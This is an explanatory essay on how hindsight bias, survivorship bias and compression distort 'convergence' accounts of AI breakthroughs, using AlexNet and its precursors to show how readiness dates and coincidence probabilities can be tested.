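# Hindsight and survivorship bias in stories of converging AI breakthroughs

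## What convergence stories say and how they can mislead

A convergence story explains a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) as the result of computing power, data and method becoming available together. The standard example is AlexNet, a program that recognises the contents of photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, and in 2012 it won the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in image recognition, by a wide margin. Many people date the present AI boom from that win, and they usually explain the win by saying that the three inputs had never been available together before. They also use this explanation to predict future breakthroughs, so it matters how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the way people tell the story.

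### The story as people tell it

The shortest version comes from Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train AlexNet. In an interview at the Computer History Museum in September 2024, she said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time", meaning neural networks, big data and computing on graphics chips.

The journalist Timothy Lee quotes the remark in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* and builds a longer history around three people he calls visionaries. Hinton promoted neural networks for decades while most of the field had given them up. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, spent heavily on CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use graphics chips for other work. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, and by the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70 percent.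 Li set out in 2007 to build ImageNet, an image collection far larger than her colleagues thought useful, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". On Lee's account, AlexNet needed both CUDA and ImageNet, although Huang was not thinking of neural networks when he created CUDA and Li was hardly thinking of them when she began ImageNet.

Institutions have adopted the same version of the story. Hsu (2025), a curator at the museum where Li spoke, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that by 2012 "the time was ripe for AlexNet". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* groups the work of seven prizewinners, including Hinton, Huang and Li, into three "pillars": algorithms, hardware and datasets.

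An earlier account, *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017), credits the recent progress of AI to a "perfect storm" of three ingredients: massive data, scalable computer systems, and broad access to both through free software and rented computing. It leaves method off the list, treating it as something these conditions let researchers try on a larger scale. It also spreads the storm over two decades, whereas Li speaks of a moment. The number three depends partly on who tells the story, since Lee's history relies on at least two further ingredients, Google's image search and a website for hiring casual labour. Without them, nobody could have assembled ImageNet at a bearable cost.

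### What the three inputs were

A neural network consists of many simple mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, gives each a weight, combines them and passes the result on. In an image recogniser, the first layer takes in the brightness of every pixel, and the last gives a probability for each possible answer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The network is run on example images for which people already know the answer, and after each one, the connections that pushed towards that answer are slightly strengthened and those that pushed away from it are weakened. Researchers work out which way to move each weight using backpropagation, a procedure that starts at the last layer and works back to the first, using the corrections for each layer to derive those for the layer before it. Hinton and two colleagues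 made it popular in 1986. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. It was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun had developed some twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits.

Training takes a vast amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it simple and repetitive. An ordinary computer's central processor does calculations more or less one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw video games, has hundreds of small processors that work on different parts of the picture at once, and backpropagation also happens to divide well into parts that can be computed at the same time. The Toronto team used two Nvidia cards with 512 of these processors each. Lee estimates a speedup of hundreds of times over a central processor.

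A labelled dataset is a collection of examples with the right answer attached to each. ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories, and labelling them took the most work. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Workers hired online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk finished in two years, with three people looking at every picture.

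A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers can compare their systems. ImageNet became one in 2010, when Li's group turned a part of it (1,000 categories, about 1.4 million images) into the yearly contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the rules. Teams trained their systems on the published images and then ran them on new ones whose labels the organisers generally kept back. The score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. If e is 0 for an image when one of the five guesses matches the label, and 1 when none does, then over N images

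error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N.

The organisers allowed five guesses because they could afford only one label per image, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. A system that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. They also tried a strict one-guess score and a score that penalised near misses less than larger errors. All three scores ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 error.

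AlexNet had the right label among its five guesses for about 85 percent of the images, some ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. A year later, the vast majority of entrants were using convolutional networks. The score measures only how well a system names one object in a photograph from the web, so it cannot by itself establish that AlexNet changed the whole of AI.

### From one leap to the next

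Most retellings of AlexNet also draw a lesson from it. Sidecar's *How AI Learned to See the World*, a company blog post, concludes that the pieces of a technology can exist for decades without effect and that, once they converge, "progress happens not gradually but in sudden leaps". WorkOS's *From data scarcity to abundance* (2026), a software company's notes on a live interview with Li, has a section headed "Breakthroughs are usually convergences". Neither is research, and they serve here only as examples of a common way of reasoning. Davison applies the same reasoning to robotics in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, writing that the field is "still waiting for its moment" because nobody has a central store of robot data comparable to what ImageNet was for vision.

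The inference is roughly that a leap followed when certain inputs were first combined in 2012, so another may follow when someone combines other inputs. In some versions these inputs all exist but are unused, and in others all but one are ready.

People who reason this way about AI often speak of an overhang, a stock of some input that exists but that nobody has used yet. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI already exists by the time somebody develops the software, so a great many such systems probably exist soon after the first. People use the term loosely, though. One contributor to the online discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed distinguishing a stock of computing power that matters before anyone builds human-level AI from one that matters only afterwards.

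In 2020 Andy Jones applied the idea to the present. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he worried that the means to build a far more powerful system already existed and that people had not noticed. His evidence was GPT-3, a language model whose training had cost an estimated $5 million, a small sum for the largest technology companies. He expected it to prompt projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later nobody had publicised a project close to that size, which counts against his timing but is weaker evidence about whether the means already existed.

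Some people also use the idea to argue that it is safer to keep building the most capable AI the hardware allows, so that no backlog of unused hardware forms and leads to sudden change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their reasons is that intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in the inputs could still abruptly change what a system can do.

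Lee grants that the current race to train huge models on huge datasets can be seen as a direct application of AlexNet's lessons. But he wonders whether the better lesson is that it is a mistake to become too attached to conventional wisdom, including the wisdom about scale. Because this one episode can support opposing lessons, it is weak evidence for either.

### Three ways the telling can go wrong

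Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge it more predictable or inevitable than it seemed before. After a couple divorces, for example, friends who were happy for them at the wedding recall that they always had doubts. Psychologists have produced the effect in experiments, and it is easy to spot in the language of convergence stories. Hsu describes ImageNet and CUDA as "waiting for the right circumstances to shine", a description that depends on knowing what came next. Li remembers the time before the breakthrough differently. The 2011 ImageNet contest drew fewer entries than the first one, its winner barely improved on the 2010 result, and she began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. By then ImageNet had been public for two years and Hinton's group had been training networks with CUDA since 2009, yet Li, one of the best-placed people in the field, did not see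 a breakthrough coming.

Survivorship bias is a different fault. It means drawing conclusions from successes while the failures are missing from view. Someone whose grandmother's refrigerator still runs after sixty years may conclude that manufacturers used to build them to last, because the ones that broke were thrown away long ago. Lee's three visionaries raise the same worry. All of them held to an unpopular idea for years and turned out to be right, but plenty of other people have held to unpopular ideas for years and nobody writes their history. The general fault is called selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power, data and method came together in fifty fields and that a leap followed in five. Anyone who reads only the histories of those five will find a convergence behind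 every leap and may come to expect a leap from every convergence, although the true rate, or base rate, is one in ten.

Compression means retelling years of gradual preparatory work as a single event. Li's talk of a "moment" does this, and so does the phrase "for the first time". Hsu uses that phrase too, but he also reports that Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for a smaller image collection and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. He adds that DanNet, a GPU-trained network from a Swiss laboratory, had won four image contests in 2011. "First" is true only if one leaves out smaller datasets. It would be unfair to blame Li for all of this, since people who quote a speaker also compress what she said. In the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), a summary of her conversation there, she starts from a 1956 conference and gives due place to the statistical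 methods that spread through the field in the 1990s.

An account can have one of these flaws without another. Lee's covers much of the preparatory work, going back to the single-layer networks of the 1950s, so the criticism about compression barely applies to it, but the one about survivorship fully applies.

### A biased story can still be true

None of the three charges settles whether the inputs caused the result. For example, a house fire might start when a worn cable sparks beside a dry curtain. The neighbours say afterwards that it was bound to happen, which is hindsight. Nobody has counted the houses with worn cables and dry curtains that never burned. The newspaper report covers only the evening of the fire, though the cable had been fraying for ten years. All three complaints are fair, but the spark and the curtain still caused the fire.

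How Lee came to pick AlexNet likewise has no bearing on whether the argument about it is right. The best causal evidence in Lee's account is a comparison with a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998. That network had seven layers and a design much like AlexNet's, but only 60,000 adjustable weights, a thousandth as many. Lee argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough, and that even with a supercomputer he would have lacked the images. This argument might be wrong, but only because of facts about chips and images.

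Hindsight bias makes people too confident that the result was inevitable, survivorship bias makes convergences seem to succeed more often than they do, and compressing the story makes the breakthrough seem more sudden than it was. Inevitability, success rate and suddenness are what forecasters want to learn from the story. It could well be true both that the three inputs produced AlexNet and that a current overhang is poor evidence of a coming leap.

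A reader can best test a convergence story by first restating it as claims that could turn out false. The next steps are to reconstruct the preparatory work, measure the jump, look up what people expected beforehand, count the convergences that produced little, and see what happens when researchers change one input at a time. The reader then needs to guard against the opposite error, making every jump look gradual, before applying the same checks to breakthroughs after AlexNet.

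## Turning the story into claims that can fail

A convergence story usually makes four claims: that each input was necessary for the result (necessity), that the inputs became ready within a short time of each other (joint arrival), that performance left its earlier trend (suddenness), and that inputs which become available together usually produce a leap in performance (generality). Each claim can be false while the others are true, but people who defend the story often answer an objection to one by defending another. For example, if someone objects that AlexNet's method dates from the 1980s, a defender might reply that it was useless until fast chips and large image collections existed. The reply may be true, but it supports necessity when the objection was about joint arrival.

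### What would refute each claim

People state claims of necessity most boldly, as Lee does for both ImageNet and CUDA in the Understanding AI article. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is just as firm about hardware, arguing that earlier data would not have been enough without the computing power.

A single case of somebody getting the same result without an input refutes the claim that the input was necessary. But the claim can mean that without the input there would have been no result ever, no result by 2012, or no result at a price a university could pay. The Toronto team trained AlexNet on graphics chips for five to six days. At a hundredth of the speed, the same training would have taken about a year and a half, which is very slow but possible. So the team may have needed graphics chips only to get the result in a reasonable time.

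Dates can also refute a claim that an input was necessary, because a result can't depend on something that came later. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review for engineers, gives several reasons for the success of 2012. One is ImageNet, which it describes as necessary for that year's spectacular success. Another is software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, but those came out years later, and Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code. The list may also be meant to cover the boom that followed, but these libraries can't explain the success of 2012.

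Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the ImageNet contest, are more careful. They write that the large amount of training data, together with an efficient implementation and GPUs, made it possible to learn neural networks directly from images. On their account this combination was enough, but they leave open whether another would have worked as well.

The claim of joint arrival fails if the factors became ready further apart in time than the story allows. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a survey, attributes the successes of the early 2010s to "a confluence of three factors". Its short chronology starts with neural networks in the 1940s, followed by deep ones in the 1960s and a digit-reading network in 1989. The confluence took about seventy years if counted from the 1940s.

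The claim that a breakthrough was sudden fails if the result lies close to the trend of earlier results, and whether it does depends on the measure. AlexNet's lead of about ten points may not be a break from the trend, because *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody had entered a deep learning system in the 2010 and 2011 contests. The lead therefore shows how far apart two families of methods were when one of them first appeared in the contest, and neural networks could have been improving slowly elsewhere for years. On a different measure, the computation used to train each model, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) places the acceleration around 2010, two years before AlexNet.

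Forecasters need the claim to hold in general, and a single history cannot support that. A list of cases in which all the inputs were available, gathered without regard to how they turned out, would refute the claim if little followed in them. "Usually" also needs a number, such as more than half the time, because without one the claim easily becomes too vague to fail. A reader who commented on Lee's article concluded that every new technology is a new combination of existing ones. If that is right, every technology that flopped was also a new combination, so the lesson doesn't help predict which combinations will lead to a leap.

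### Setting the readiness dates

An input's readiness date is the date when it became good and cheap enough for the result in question. A historian could defend at least four dates for AlexNet's method. Kunihiko Fukushima published a layered image-recognition network of the same general type in 1980. LeCun trained one with backpropagation in 1989 and described his seven-layer version in 1998. In 2012, AlexNet added improvements such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

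The hardware could date from 1999, when Nvidia released what it called the first GPU, from 2006, when it announced CUDA, or from 2010, when the graphics card model the Toronto team used went on sale. There are fewer plausible dates for the data. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* dates the first ImageNet paper to 2009. Li had earlier built a collection called Caltech 101, but it held only 9,000 images in 101 categories.

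With the data fixed at 2009, these dates give twelve combinations. The table shows the number of years between the earliest and latest input in each.

| Date of the method | Hardware 1999 | Hardware 2006 | Hardware 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| 1989 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 1998 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2012 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose one historian dates each input from the first public version that worked in roughly the form AlexNet used. She picks 1989, 2006 and 2009, a window of 20 years. Another dates each input from the version the team used and picks 2012, 2010 and 2009, a window of three years. Each applies a single rule throughout, so neither is cherry-picking dates, but only the second finds that the inputs arrived together.

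The date chosen for the method matters most. Only two of the twelve combinations fit within six years, and both date the method to 2012, the year of the result. This is a weakness of the second historian's rule. Engineers keep improving every part of a system until it is finished, so anyone who dates the parts by their final versions will find that they all arrived just before the success.

A better rule, based on the definition of a readiness date, is to date each input by the earliest version that would have been good enough, given the other inputs as they stood in 2012. Under this rule, dropout moves the method's date to 2012 only if AlexNet would have failed without it, which researchers can test by experiment. The rule also counts against the earliest hardware date, because AlexNet was too big for the memory of even one 2010 card and the team had to split it across two. When the evidence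 doesn't settle a date, it is more honest to keep a range and report both the widest and the narrowest window.

Mixing dating rules can produce a finding by itself. Edge's short essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* examines six celebrated AI successes between 1994 and 2015. On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old at the time and the datasets less than three. The essay suggests that a lack of data, not of algorithms, had held AI back. But it dates the algorithms from their first publication and at least some of the datasets from their latest edition. In its entry for Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, the algorithm is twenty years old, but a text collection that included Wikipedia is only one year old because it is dated from its last update. In the entry for GoogLeNet, an image recogniser of 2014, the method is 25 years old. Dated by its latest version,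 as Watson's data was, that method would have been new. Data may well have been the bottleneck in these cases, but part of the sixfold difference comes from the dating.

### Why the last piece always seems to complete the puzzle

If all three inputs are necessary, the result cannot come before the last of them is ready:

date of result ≥ latest of the three readiness dates.

A breakthrough that needs several things can only come after the last of them arrives, so somebody can always say afterwards that the final piece fell into place and success came. Friends who agree not to start dinner until everyone is there will start after the last guest arrives, whether the arrivals were spread over five minutes or three hours. Likewise, if AlexNet needed ImageNet, it had to come after ImageNet, however long the method and the chips had been available. That order is therefore not evidence of a special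 coincidence.

This last-piece effect also makes whichever input came last look more important than the others. If data arrived last in the six cases in the Edge essay, the datasets would be new at the moment of success, even though the systems needed their algorithms and chips just as much. The last input to arrive is the one that held up the result, but it isn't necessarily the most important.

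We can learn more from how far apart the inputs arrived and how long people took to succeed once they had all of them. With inputs dated 1989, 2006 and 2009, success came three years after the last one arrived. A long delay suggests that something outside the list was missing, perhaps money, skill or a person willing to try. If a result came before one of the supposedly necessary inputs, that input was not necessary.

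Forecasters face a harder version of the problem, because nobody knows which piece is the last until the result has been achieved. A field that seems to lack only data may get the data and still lack something else.

### How often chance would produce a convergence

Suppose a historian finds three readiness dates within six years of each other. How surprising this is depends on how often it would happen by chance. The simplest assumption is that each date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 30-year period, regardless of where the other two fall.

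MathPages' *Meeting Probabilities* explains the same problem in terms of people who arrive at a place at random times within an hour, each of whom waits for a while and then leaves. A six-year window in a 30-year period corresponds to a wait of 12 minutes. (Inputs differ from people in that they do not usually leave, so they all meet in the end, and the only question is how close together they arrived.)

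Let x be the window as a share of the whole period, here 6/30 = 0.2. Any of the three dates may be the earliest, which gives a factor of 3. If the earliest date falls in the first 24 years, which make up 1 − x of the period, each of the other two has a chance x of falling within the six years after it. If it falls in the last six years, the others have less room, and adding up the possibilities there gives x³/3. Therefore

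P = 3 × [(1 − x)x² + x³/3] = 3x² − 2x³.

For x = 0.2 this is 0.12 − 0.016 = 0.104, or about 10 percent. *Exact Closed-Form Formulae for Linear and Circular Continuous Scan Statistics* (Yuan, 2026) derives a general formula for the chance that three of any number of random points fall close together, which reduces to this one for three points. On average, three such dates span 15 years, half the period, so the 20-year window for AlexNet is wider than chance would usually produce.

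Now suppose the historian can choose from three candidate dates for each input, all random in the same way. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible triples, each with a 0.104 chance of fitting the window. On average, the historian will find 27 × 0.104 = 2.8 convergences, even though chance alone produced the dates.

The figure of 2.8 is an average, and because the triples share dates, the ones that fit tend to come in groups, so the average doesn't give the chance that at least one fits. We can find a lower limit for that chance by dividing the 30 years into five fixed blocks of six years. The chance that an input has at least one of its three candidates in a given block is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and the chance that all three inputs do is 0.488³, or about 12 percent. Over the five blocks, after a correction for double counting, the chance that some block contains a candidate for every input is 51 percent.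 A window that can start in any year will catch all of these cases and more, so the historian is more likely than not to find a convergence.

*Lecture 5*, a set of statistics notes on coincidences, makes the same point with birthdays. In a lecture with 85 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is only about 21 percent, so it would be a mild surprise. It would be no surprise if some two people in the room shared a birthday, because there are so many pairs. The same problem can arise even if the historian doesn't try all 27 triples on purpose, because someone who already knows how the story ends can pick each date in good faith as the one that seems natural.

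The table above has twelve combinations for AlexNet. If each has a 10.4 percent chance of fitting within six years, we would expect a little over one to fit by luck, and two do. The comparison is rough because the candidate dates for a method mark successive versions of one idea and are not random draws, but it shows no sign of an unusual coincidence.

The chance also depends on the length of the period and the width of the window, and people often choose both after seeing the dates. Shortening the period from 30 years to 15 raises the chance for a single triple from 10 to 35 percent, and lengthening it to 60 years lowers the chance to about 3 percent. Widening the window to ten years in a 30-year period raises it to 26 percent.

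Independence is the least realistic assumption. Cheaper computing helped make possible the image search and online labour behind ImageNet, and also made graphics chips faster. In the extreme case where the data and the hardware always become ready in the same year, only two independent dates remain, and the chance that they fall within the window is 2x − x², or 36 percent. If one cause drives all three inputs, they will nearly always arrive together. Their close dates are then much less surprising, and a forecaster would do better to study the common cause.

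The link can also spread the dates out. Programmers often start writing software for a chip only once the chip exists, and when people develop inputs in turn like this, the chance of a short window falls below 10 percent.

### What to write down first

Much of the trouble comes from choices people make after they know the answer. The best protection is to write down the measure, the dates, the window and the comparison cases before looking at the evidence.

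The measure should be a particular score on a particular test, with a note of which earlier results define the trend and how large a departure from it counts as a jump. It is better to date all the inputs by one written rule, such as "the earliest version that would have been good enough, at a price a university laboratory could pay", than to write down the years themselves. The window needs a length in years and a longer period to compare it with. The comparison cases should be chosen by a rule that doesn't mention success, such as including every public collection of more than a million labelled examples released between 2005 and 2015.

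It is too late to do this with AlexNet, since almost everyone who reads about it already knows the dates. AlexNet also suggested the idea of convergence to many people, so it cannot be an independent test of that idea. A reader can still ask a colleague who knows the technology but has not heard the story to set the dates, or can settle the rules using AlexNet and then apply them unchanged to cases whose outcomes the reader has not yet looked up.

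## Reconstructing the preparatory work: the case of AlexNet

To set readiness dates, a reader needs a record of what researchers had built and measured before 2012. The best place to start is the Toronto team's AlexNet paper, because its references cite earlier work the team knew. For each earlier system, it helps to note the date, what the researchers did, and the size, speed or error they reported. People outside the team may name forerunners that the paper leaves out, so those are worth looking for too.

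*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the 2012 AlexNet paper with a new prologue, so it mixes sentences from different years. In the prologue, the three researchers explain that deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" to shine. They wrote this convergence story years after the event. They claim less in the 2012 text, where they write that they trained one of the largest convolutional networks to date and got by far the best results on the contest's images. They do not claim to be the first to train such a network on graphics chips, and they compare their design with an earlier one from Switzerland.

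### The method

Fukushima's neocognitron, from about 1980, was an early convolutional network, which means it applied the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Such a network can find a shape wherever it appears and needs far fewer weights than one with separate weights for each position. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss laboratory that built DanNet, dates the neocognitron to 1979 in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and finds it very similar to then-recent contest winners. But Fukushima's training rule did not use labels, and it was in 1989 that LeCun trained the same kind of layers with backpropagation, which uses them.

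Banks began using LeCun's networks to process cheques in the mid-1990s. At one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book that Lee quotes in Understanding AI. So the method already read handwriting well enough to sell, but it did badly when LeCun and others tried it on larger, more complex images.

Some of the progress in method came from finding out which steps researchers could leave out. Many researchers came to believe that backpropagation alone could not train a network with many layers, because the corrections shrink as they pass back from one layer to the next. Some therefore began with pre-training, which sets the weights of each layer in turn without using labels. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks might just need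 more training time. They trained plain networks, with neither convolution nor pre-training, on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and distorted the digits afresh for every pass through the data. Their largest network, with 12.11 million weights, got 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong, an error of 0.35 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for the best earlier method.

AlexNet's paper lists several improvements, and its authors consider the rectified linear unit the most important feature of the network's design. This is a neuron that outputs zero if its combined input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged:

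f(x) = max(0, x).

Older networks mostly used functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs and so slow learning. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25 percent training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

Krizhevsky and colleagues credit Nair and Hinton with rectified units, but Schmidhuber, in SwissCognitive's *interview with jurgen schmidhuber* (2021), traces them to work by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1973. He also regards dropout, which the Toronto team called "recently developed", as a variant of a method Stephen Hanson published in 1990. Even if both earlier dates are right, they don't settle the readiness date, because somebody could have had each idea before anybody knew it would help to train a large image recogniser.

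Schmidhuber also argues that neither technique was really required to win vision contests, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron. These claims are compatible. If the sixfold difference also held for AlexNet, which is a rough assumption, a training run of five to six days would have taken 30 to 36 days with tanh. One such run was possible, but only ten to twelve would have fit in a year.

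### Graphics chips before and after CUDA

Until 2007, programmers had to rewrite other work as graphics operations to run it on a graphics chip. A few people did this for neural networks. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists a network by Oh and Jung from 2004. Steinkraus and colleagues followed with a two-layer network in 2005, and Chellapilla and colleagues with a convolutional network for processing documents in 2006. Cireşan and colleagues call the speed-ups in the last two projects relatively modest.

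They date the first version of CUDA to 2007, a year after Nvidia announced it. By 2009, Scherer and Behnke had trained convolutional networks on graphics chips about a hundred times faster than on a central processor. That year, Uetz and Behnke used CUDA to train a network that set a record on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, with an error of 2.87 percent. Schmidhuber's survey also lists 2009 work on graphics chips by Raina, Madhavan and Ng, and Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* adds a 2010 convolutional network by Strigl and colleagues. So several groups had combined neural networks with graphics chips well before AlexNet, but they were not part of a general rush. Lee reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

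Reported GPU speed-ups are hard to compare. The Swiss group alone gave a factor of 40 in 2010, 10 to 60 in 2011 and 50 to 100 in 2012. The factor depends on the size of the network and on how well the CPU version is written, so a reader should record the baseline with the number.

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimate in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics chips added a further factor of 50 to 100, for a combined factor of 3 to 6 million. Measured in tenfold steps, ordinary processors account for nearly five and graphics chips for at most two. Most of the increase therefore built up gradually over twenty years, through improvements that the story of AlexNet usually leaves out. Both were probably needed, since training that took days with a graphics chip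 would have taken a year or more without one.

### Collections of labelled images

Li checked the roughly 9,000 photographs of Caltech 101 herself over a few months. PASCAL VOC, a leading computer vision benchmark, was still fairly small in 2012, with 21,738 images in 20 classes. The 2012 ImageNet contest had about 66 times as many, with 1,431,167 images in 1,000 classes, according to the contest organisers' comparison reported in KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*.

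There were other collections in between. Krizhevsky described CIFAR-10 in his 2009 master's thesis on learning from "tiny images". It has 50,000 training photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues also mention LabelMe, which had hundreds of thousands of images with their objects outlined. But ImageNet was much larger than other collections of everyday photographs with checked labels, which makes the data the strongest part of the single-moment account.

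Researchers had learned to stretch small collections of labelled pictures, so the number of pictures doesn't fully describe the data a network learned from. Cireşan and colleagues distorted the digits anew for every pass, so their network rarely trained on the same picture twice. The Toronto team cut random patches out of each photograph and mirrored them, which enlarged their training set by a factor of 2,048. The resulting examples depended heavily on one another, as they point out, and mirroring a photograph of a dog didn't add another breed to the set.

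### The Swiss networks

The closest precedent for AlexNet came from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described convolutional networks trained on graphics cards with backpropagation and without pre-training. The team's computer had four Nvidia cards, two of them GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky later used. For the largest networks, one pass through the training data took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on the central processor. The team reported the best published results on two image collections, with error rates of 2.53 percent on NORB and 19.51 percent on CIFAR-10. They concluded that their networks seemed to be the best adaptive image recognisers, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

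The group then won a series of contests. In a March 2012 announcement, Schmidhuber (2012) listed first and second place in an online contest for recognising German traffic signs in January 2011 and a win in Chinese handwriting that June. His later page, *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, lists four image contests that DanNet won, in May and August 2011 and in March and September 2012. Hsu puts all four in 2011. This small error matters because the last win, for finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue, came about a month before the ImageNet organisers released their full results on 13 October 2012.

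Cireşan and colleagues classified traffic signs by averaging the outputs of 25 networks, and got 0.54 percent wrong. They reported that people made twice as many errors. The task involved only 43 kinds of sign and 26,640 training images, so one might dismiss this as success on a small problem.

It is harder to dismiss their work on Chinese characters. The table compares the network they used for scanned handwriting with AlexNet.

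| | Swiss network for Chinese characters (February 2012) | AlexNet (autumn 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 938,679 | about 1.2 million |
| Categories | 3,755 | 1,000 |
| Pixels per image | 48 × 48, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Adjustable weights | about 3.5 million | 60 million |
| Training time on graphics cards | a few days | 5 to 6 days |
| Error | 6.5 percent | 15.3 percent (top-5) |
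| Error of the nearest rival | 10.01 percent | 26.2 percent (top-5) |

The figure of 3.5 million is calculated from the published layer sizes, assuming full connections between neighbouring layers. The Swiss network had more than three quarters as many training images as AlexNet and nearly four times as many categories. But each of AlexNet's images contained 65 times as many input values, and photographs of objects vary far more than written characters do.

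In February 2012, the Swiss group also cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, from the previous record of 18.50 percent to 11.21 percent, a reduction of 39 percent. Their reduction on the scanned Chinese characters was 35 percent, and AlexNet's error was 42 percent below that of the next-best entry. Equal percentages on different tests do not mean equal progress, but the CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence that neural networks had made large gains on photographs before AlexNet.

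CIFAR-10 also allows a rough comparison of the two laboratories. The best score Krizhevsky and colleagues mention is an 11 percent error rate from a four-layer network, almost exactly the same as the best Swiss result. Cireşan and colleagues, however, averaged eight networks to reach theirs, and their individual networks got about 16 percent wrong on unprocessed images. The Toronto team thus seems to have had better individual networks, perhaps because of its improvements to the method.

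AlexNet mainly added size. It handled larger images with more weights, which forced the Toronto team to split the network between two GPUs. A network with so many weights easily memorises its training images, so the team also needed stronger regularisation, meaning measures such as dropout that reduce memorisation. Finally, the team chose a contest that the field cared about. Many vision researchers regarded digits and CIFAR images as toy problems, but they could not say that about ImageNet.

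### From 60,000 weights to 60 million

Lee's comparison between LeCun's network of 1998 and AlexNet leaves out the networks in between. The plain network of 2010, with 12.11 million weights, was already 200 times the size of LeCun's and a fifth the size of AlexNet. Plain networks arguably use many more weights than convolutional ones for the same job, but even among convolutional networks, the one for Chinese characters was 58 times the size of LeCun's, and AlexNet was 17 times the size of that one. On either count, much of the thousandfold growth happened before AlexNet.

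The number of weights is also a poor measure of how much the network changed, because it mostly reflects the size of one layer. About 38 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights are in the first of its three final layers, in which every neuron connects to every output of the layer before. Each of the five convolutional layers has at most 1 percent of the weights, yet the team found that removing any one of these layers made the results worse.

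Still, the Swiss figures support Lee's main argument about LeCun, that he lacked the computing power. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that their network for Chinese characters would have needed more than a year on an ordinary processor of their time. Processors in the early 1990s were tens of thousands of times slower.

### Speech recognition in Toronto

The other near-precedent came from Hinton's own group, which used CUDA in 2009 to train a neural network to recognise speech. Lee quotes a magazine article by Steven Witt in which Hinton recalls telling a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. Hinton then asked the company for a free one, and it refused. According to Hsu, Hinton's students were by then beginning to use graphics chips for both speech and images, and their first successes came in speech.

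If Hinton's memory is right, the advice to train neural networks on these chips was public three years before AlexNet. But he was a participant telling the story long after he had turned out to be right, and hindsight bias affects this kind of evidence most. He also gives no error rate, so we cannot compare the size of the speech result with that of the image results. A dated conference paper would be better evidence on both points.

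AlexNet differed from the speech work in using another kind of network, a much larger set of labelled pictures and a public contest. The group had already practised using graphics chips in the speech work, which was also a precedent for combining two of the inputs. The success of that work made AlexNet's less surprising, at least to people who knew about the speech work.

### A year of adjustments

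In March 2025, the Computer History Museum and Google published the source code of the 2012 version of AlexNet. Hsu had first contacted Krizhevsky about it in 2020, and the negotiations took five years. A team at Google had to help identify the right version because many versions exist. Several programs shared as AlexNet are later reconstructions from the paper.

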